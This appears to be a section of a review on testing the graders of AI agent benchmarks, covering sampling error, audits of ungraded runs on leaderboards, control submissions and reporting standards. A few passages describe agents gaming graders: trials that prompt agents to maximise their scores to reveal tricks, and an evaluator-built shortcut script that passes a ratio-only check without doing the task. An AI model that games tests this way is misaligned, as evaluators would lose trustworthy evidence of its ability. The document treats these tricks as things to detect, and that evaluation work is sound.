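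Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty in a score more than adding attempts at the same tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) splits this uncertainty into a part from differences between tasks and a part from repeated runs of the same task. More attempts shrink only the second part. If the results of two attempts at the same sudo L7 task have a correlation of 0.5, the interval around a score of 50% is 10.3 points either way. Unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 8.9 points, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 7.3.

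Sampling error also tends to inflate the top score, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this overstates the winner's score by more than one point on 7 of 14 benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, several models are effectively tied for the lead, including 13 models on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 4 Argon's eight-point lead in *GDP.xlsx* (38.3% against 30.3% for the runner-up) may be due to sampling error, since the interval could be as wide as 11 points either way.

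Whether sampling error or grading error matters more depends on the score. Fable 5.2's overall MKA score has a sampling interval of about ±2.5 points, while correcting for grading errors changes it by 0.4 points. For an agent that truly scored 20%, the grader would add five points, and testing it on a thousand more tasks would not remove that error.

### Episodes that nobody graded

All this arithmetic assumes that the grader ran. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* audits two public leaderboards and finds that sometimes it didn't.

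The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran nine models on tau-bench's airline tasks with two sets of agent software, one written for the benchmark and one, called the Generalist, meant for any task. The Generalist scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks whose solution uses the database, so a reader would conclude that general-purpose software is worse at this job.

The benchmark grades a conversation only after the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and quit, and the simulated customer often never sent the signal. The grader ran on 98% of the specialised agent's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's, and the software recorded the rest as failures.

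The audit replayed the agents' recorded actions and graded the missing conversations under the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, level with its rival's. The leaderboard had a false-fail rate of about 30% for the Generalist and almost zero for its rival.

Much of the gain came from tasks where the agent only had to leave the database unchanged, which the rule passes by default. But the score also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that required a change, and the agent had made the required change itself in all 23 conversations that newly passed on these tasks. The tie is in the results pooled across the nine models, and the Generalist still trails for seven of them (previously eight), mostly by a few points.

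The second leaderboard belongs to tau2-bench, which lets people regrade saved runs with newer software. Its regrading command checks for one particular agent name to determine whether the agent worked alone or with a simulated user. Four files from telecom tasks had a slightly different agent name, so the command rebuilt the test environment without the user's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. The command warned about individual calls but raised no error and still printed a final score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which points to the name check as the cause.

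Correcting a grader can also change a ranking. After an announced fix to tau2-bench's banking tasks, one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Another release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks without warning that old and new scores weren't comparable. Regrading four older files under the new criteria changed scores by −7 to +2.5 points and reversed the order of two models.

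HAL's cost column also counted some model calls twice, which doubled the reported cost of 70 of the 134 runs with logs. One run that cost $74.99 was listed at $149.98. In addition, 68% of HAL's 2,334 archived airline records listed the grader's actions as the agent's. In 58 of those records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution.

HAL's maintainers reproduced all three of its faults and added notices to the leaderboard within five weeks of the report. They now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound. The published numbers are unchanged. As of early November, tau2-bench's maintainers had not replied.

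The audit proposes these checks, most of which need only data that the software already has:

| Check | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|
| Publish the share of attempts that the grader actually graded | The Generalist's missing grades |
| Count each model call once, and report the ratio between the raw total and this count | The doubled costs |
| Label every recorded action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's | The grader's actions in the agent's record |
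| Name the grader's version beside each score, and list every verdict that changes in a regrade | Rankings that moved because the grader changed |
| Stop a regrade if too many replayed calls give different results | The collapsed telecom scores |
| Store a list of known errors inside the downloadable data | Faults that a notice on a website can't show to people who already have the files |

The first check is probably the most useful for the effort it takes. A score of "30%, with 51% of attempts graded" would have made most readers suspicious. The share graded matters even more because benchmarks treat missing grades differently. Garre and colleagues exclude timed-out attempts from the pass rate, while HAL counted ungraded conversations as failures, so the same unfinished work could raise one score and lower another.

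## How should a grader be tested before its scores are used?

An evaluator can catch many grading faults before publishing any scores by giving the grader work whose correct grade is already known. The test has five steps:

1. Experts label a fresh sample of agents' work without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample covers every type of criterion and includes plenty of met and unmet ones.
2. The grader marks control submissions, which the evaluator has built to deserve a particular grade.
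3. The evaluator repeats the grading and tries a different judge model.
4. People read the disagreements to find out whether the grader, the label or the criterion is wrong.
5. The evaluator revises the rubric or the grader, freezes both, and tests them on new cases.

### What a test can reveal

Even a grader that only has to compare two numbers can be badly wrong. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) ran LAMBDA, a data-analysis agent system, on 153 tasks that each had a single number as the answer. A strict parser, which used no model, searched the output for a number within 2% of the expected one. If it found none, GPT-4o-mini read the whole output, picked out the intended answer and accepted it if it was within 3%. A person then read every transcript and judged 72 answers right and 81 wrong.

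| Grader | Right answers accepted (of 72) | Wrong answers accepted (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict parser that takes the last number in the output | 19 | 0 |
| Strict parser that first finds the passage answering the question | 62 | 0 |
| The second parser, then the model | 70 | 0 |

With the first grader, the agent would have appeared to solve 12% of the tasks instead of 47%. The second parser also made mistakes. In one task, the agent printed the correct probability, 0.61, followed by several rows of data, but the parser returned 2, taken from an instruction in the code to round to two decimal places.

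No grader accepted a wrong answer, but the true false-pass rate could still be above zero. When a test finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which is 3.7% for 81 wrong answers.

The labels came from one person who had seen the automatic grades. That matters less when checking numbers than when judging a chart. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been defensible. In one case, the agent reported a one-sided p-value of 0.006 where the benchmark expected the two-sided 0.012.

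Zheng and Hsu suggest a faster human review, in which a person reads excerpts of up to 100 characters. Judgments made this way matched the final labels in 89% of cases. The last grader in the table matched those labels in 99%, so the excerpts would be a poor way to check that grader. They are more useful for choosing which transcripts to read in full.

### Choosing what the experts label

A grader can be accurate on one type of criterion and nearly useless on another. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) classifies criteria along four axes, which can also serve as a checklist for the sample. The examples here are from the sales job.

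| Axis | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation surface | What does the grader examine? | Cells, the rendered page, the closing message |
| Verification mechanism | How does it check? | A script, a model judge |
| Scoring semantics | How does the verdict count? | Weighted credit, or failure of the whole task |
| Criterion origin | Where does the criterion come from? | The manager's request, or an implied duty such as the August warning |

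The sample also needs enough examples of each verdict. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software for grading with rubrics and measuring how reliable the grades are. On 100 chatbot conversations, its judge gave the expected label for response length 81% of the time, but it recognised 70% of the responses labelled too short and only 14% of those labelled too long. A model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so these figures are weak evidence of how the judge would do on real work, but they show how an average can hide poor accuracy on one label.

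Autorubric reports ordinary kappa for yes-or-no criteria. For ordered scales, it adds rank correlation and weighted kappa, which gives more weight to larger disagreements. On the four ordered scales in the same test, the judge chose the exact level 38% to 58% of the time and came within one level 85% to 93% of the time.

Good statistics can't make up for evidence the grader doesn't have. The version of Autorubric tested in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) reads the trajectory but has no direct access to the files the agent delivered, so in the sales job it could not look at the chart.

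In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research and practitioners' reports, Jarmak (2026) advises having experts agree on the labels before anyone builds the grader. If two experts can't apply a criterion consistently, a grader that matches one of them may only reproduce that person's habits.

Jarmak also shows that a random sample can contain too few defects to measure how reliably a grader detects them. If 20 of 1,000 pieces of work have a clear defect, a random sample of 100 will contain about two of them. If the grader misses one of those two, its measured detection rate drops by 50 percentage points. Testers can instead sample more of the rare cases, then weight each group by its real frequency when estimating overall accuracy.

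### How many labels?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know the false-pass rate on jobs like the sales workbook to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Only criteria that the experts mark as unmet count towards this. If *p* is the expected false-pass rate, the number needed is roughly:

unmet criteria = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

| Expected false-pass rate | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points |
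|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (about the rate in MKA) | 100 | 278 | 625 |
| 15% | 196 | 544 | 1,225 |

The formula assumes independent verdicts, but errors on the same deliverable tend to cluster. Suppose the rubric has seven criteria and the average attempt misses a quarter of them, or 1.75. If errors within an attempt have a correlation of 0.3, the number needed rises from 100 to about 123, a factor of 1 + (1.75 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.225.

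The plan could then look like this:

| Stage | Attempts | Criteria to label | Expected unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, for revising the rubric and grader | 20 | 140 | 35 |
| Final test, on different jobs | 70 | 490 | 122 |

Two experts labelling everything would produce 1,260 labels and need some extra time to settle disagreements. The attempts should come from several agents. If agents met 90% of the criteria, the final test would need about twice as many attempts to include enough unmet criteria. Adding work from weaker agents would provide them with fewer labels, but weaker agents' mistakes may be easier to spot, which would make the grader look better than it is on strong agents' work.

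The planned sample is large enough only for the question it was designed to answer. Each of the seven types of criterion would have about 17 unmet cases, so even if the grader wrongly passed none of the cases of one type, its true false-pass rate for that type could still be as high as about 18%. Comparing the grader's error rates on two agents' work would need a full sample for each agent, and the difference would still have a margin of error of about seven points, too large to detect the five-point difference that could explain Claude Fable 5.2's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon on MKA.

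### Submissions with known grades

Control submissions need far fewer expert labels, and they can expose faults that a random sample would miss.

| Control | In the sales job | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | An empty folder and the message "All done" | Nothing met |
| Reference solution | The expert's workbook, page and warning | Everything met |
| Valid alternative | Months across the sheet, lines instead of bars, a differently worded warning | Everything met |
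| One planted fault | The expert's work with the August warning deleted | Only the warning criterion unmet |

Grading an empty folder can expose a badly worded criterion. "The chart does not show missing data as zero" is literally true when there is no chart, so a grader could reasonably mark it as met. The rubric would also need to require a chart.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests general-purpose agents in simulated environments, runs controls like these automatically. The reference solution must get full marks using only the tools an agent has, and an agent that finishes immediately must not count as successful. Another 147 submissions each contain a fault and must fail on exactly the part of the score that the fault targets, which also catches overlapping criteria.

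*AGIBenchmark* acknowledges that passing these checks shows only that the scorer and the reference agree. If the expert misread the sales request, the reference solution would still get full marks.

Valid alternatives are harder to invent, because the evaluator may not think of them. In the flight-booking test that Anthropic describes, Claude found a loophole that the test's designers had not foreseen. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, collects three independent solutions to each task to find valid results that the reference lacks. An evaluator could use such solutions as controls after an expert has checked them.

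*OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, submits the unchanged starting design and checks that it gets the expected baseline score. In separate trials, it explicitly tells agents to maximise their scores, which can reveal tricks that ordinary attempts don't.

Evaluators can also write a shortcut themselves to test whether the grader accepts it. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (2026), a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, rebuilds a task in which agents fit curves to the peaks in a material's light spectrum and report a ratio. A Korean summary of the guide, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), describes a script that skipped the fitting and only read the peaks' heights. The script got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The guide's solution was to check the fitted values as well.

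Planted faults are usually more obvious than real ones, so the evaluator should report a grader's results on them separately from its false-pass rate on real work. For example, a deleted warning is easier to notice than a vague warning on the third sheet, but agents are more likely to produce the vague one.

### Repeats, other judges and disagreements

Grading the pilot attempts three times with the same judge model shows which criteria get inconsistent verdicts. Grading them again with a different model then shows which conclusions depend on the choice of judge.

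Rao and Callison-Burch had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, judge three research agents on 65 questions with 931 criteria. The judges ranked the agents in the same order and agreed 78.5% of the time on individual criteria (kappa 0.53). But the winner's lead was 7.2 points with Claude, which chance would be unlikely to produce, and 3.9 points with Gemini, which chance could easily produce. An evaluator who used only one judge would not have known that the claim of a clear winner depended on which judge was used.

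Accuracy depended more on the choice of judge than on the settings. On the chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash chose the expected label 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. Adding examples, shuffling the answer options or taking a vote among repeated runs changed a judge's accuracy by at most 5.4 points, and sometimes lowered it. Each configuration ran only once, so the small differences are uncertain.

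Repeated grading and a second judge can reveal disagreements, but somebody has to read them to determine which verdict is correct. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which builds coding benchmarks automatically, engineers reviewed 58 verdicts and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were false fails, in which the grader penalised agents for omitting details, such as particular priority values, that appeared in the original programmer's solution but not in the task description.

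A better judge model would probably have made the same mistakes, because the fault was in the task. The count of five may be too low, because the engineers saw the grader's reasoning before rating it and only one engineer reviewed each task.

Reading the runs can also show why an agent failed, even when the grader was correct to fail it. In the Hugging Face test, gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times. The result file was missing in 11 of those runs, and the other two had bad fits. All 13 were real failures, but a developer would need to fix quite different problems for each kind.

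Suppose most disagreements in the sales pilot are about whether the chart is readable, and the two experts also disagree about it. The evaluator could replace that criterion with narrower ones about overlapping labels and distinguishable colours. If the grader instead keeps passing work that hides the warning on a spare sheet, the evaluator should specify in the criterion where the warning must appear. Comparing several attempts, as RubricCraft does, can suggest further fixes.

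The pilot attempts then can't be used to measure the final error rate, because the evaluator has adjusted the rubric to fit them. Jarmak warns that even new attempts can be too similar if they are variants of the same task, so the final test should use different tasks. The evaluator should also decide what error rate is acceptable before seeing the result, because it is tempting to accept whatever rate the test finds, such as 12%.

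### Experiment or experience?

Experiments support some of these steps better than others. Zheng and Hsu measured how much a parser can distort scores, and Rao and Callison-Burch measured the effect of changing the judge. Other researchers have shown that batching, prompt wording and repeated votes affect accuracy. The label counts follow from standard statistics, though they depend on guesses about how often errors occur and how they cluster.

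The advice on control submissions comes mainly from people who build benchmarks. Controls would have caught some known faults, including the empty answers that passed in tau-bench, but no experiment has measured what share of grading errors controls find. Steunebrink also recommends controls and a pilot with human judges, based on published audits and direct experience of building benchmarks.

Jarmak's chapter on model graders is unusually open about the strength of its evidence. It rates five of its sources as strong and seven as only directional, and lists none that corroborate the others. In one of the strong sources, people labeled 115 disputed cases, and the researchers checked model judges against those labels before having five models vote on all 1,902 cases. This shows that the procedure is practical, but not that it produces better grades than a simpler one.

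Jarmak's own systems appear only as illustrations. One has strict agreement thresholds that have never been applied to a live evaluation, and another requires expert labels that don't exist yet.

### After the grader goes into use

A test result applies to one combination of judge, prompt, rubric and software. Jarmak advises recording the grader version, rubric version and threshold with every human review, because otherwise nobody can tell why the error rate has changed. A company can update a model without changing its public name, so the record also needs a date.

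The evaluator should version the judge and rubric together. If the evaluator replaces the judge and rewrites a criterion at the same time, a five-point rise in scores could come from either change or from better agents. Grading a fixed set of old attempts with each combination of judge and rubric would separate the effects. Rerunning the controls after every change takes little effort, but Jarmak recommends a new comparison with expert labels whenever the subject, rubric, response format or model generation changes.

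Not every change needs new grading. Heiner and colleagues, for example, can apply a new scoring rule to their stored verdicts.

Human reviewers should also keep checking a sample of the grader's verdicts, including passes that nobody has questioned. Suppose the sales grader returns 1,000 verdicts in a month, 900 of them passes. Experts review all 100 fails and find that 80 are correct. They also review 200 randomly chosen passes and find that four are wrong.

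Four wrong passes in the sample of 200 correspond to about 18 among all 900 passes. The month's work contained about 80 + 18 = 98 unmet criteria, so the false-pass rate was 18/98, or 18%. Without scaling up the sample of passes, the rate would appear to be 4/84, or 5%. An evaluator who reviewed only the fails would have found no false passes.

The sample contains only four wrong passes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to over 30%. A monthly check of this size can detect a large drop in the grader's accuracy but not a small one.

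### What to publish with a score

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines for model judges, recommends publishing the judge's model family, version, size, date of access, sampling settings, prompts and cost. Studies often leave these details out, and some identify the judge only as "ChatGPT".

Benchmark papers often omit details too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, supposedly for the same model, that differed by about ten points. The scores came from runs with different agent software, and neither report included enough detail to show whether they were comparable.

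An audit scored twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark and grader, the agent software, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models or fully identified the software environment. The audit found many omissions but no false statements.

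Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the category for agent software, which doesn't apply to the older tests, lowers the agent papers' average. Their figures don't support this, because the average without that category would be 0.36. One person did the audit's scoring in a single pass. All twelve papers date from 2024 or earlier, so the audit provides little evidence about current practice.

The agent software around a model can change its score considerably. The Korean summary cites a study of Terminal-Bench in which switching this software while keeping the same OpenAI models lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when the agents had more time, so much of it came from the time limit.

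More recent benchmarks disclose more, but not everything. Koc and colleagues name ShellBench's judge, its effort setting and the software it runs in. But their published data don't show where each accepted attempt's grade came from, so outsiders can't check how the judge performed on particular runs.

Publishing the full rubric can inflate the scores of agents that have seen it. An evaluator who keeps the criteria private can still publish the grader's version and error rates, along with a few retired tasks and their rubrics.

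Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a template that evaluation software can fill in automatically. It has a field for the grader's version but none for its error rates, which Zheng and Hsu recommend publishing beside the score. For the sales grader, an invented entry with both might read:

```
Score:         77% of criteria by weight; all attempts graded
Judge:         model, version, effort setting and date of use
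Rubric:        version 3, frozen before the final test
Expert labels: 490 criteria from 70 attempts, 122 of them unmet
False passes:  9 of 122 (7%; plausible range 4-14%)
False fails:   8 of 368 (2%; plausible range 1-6%)
```
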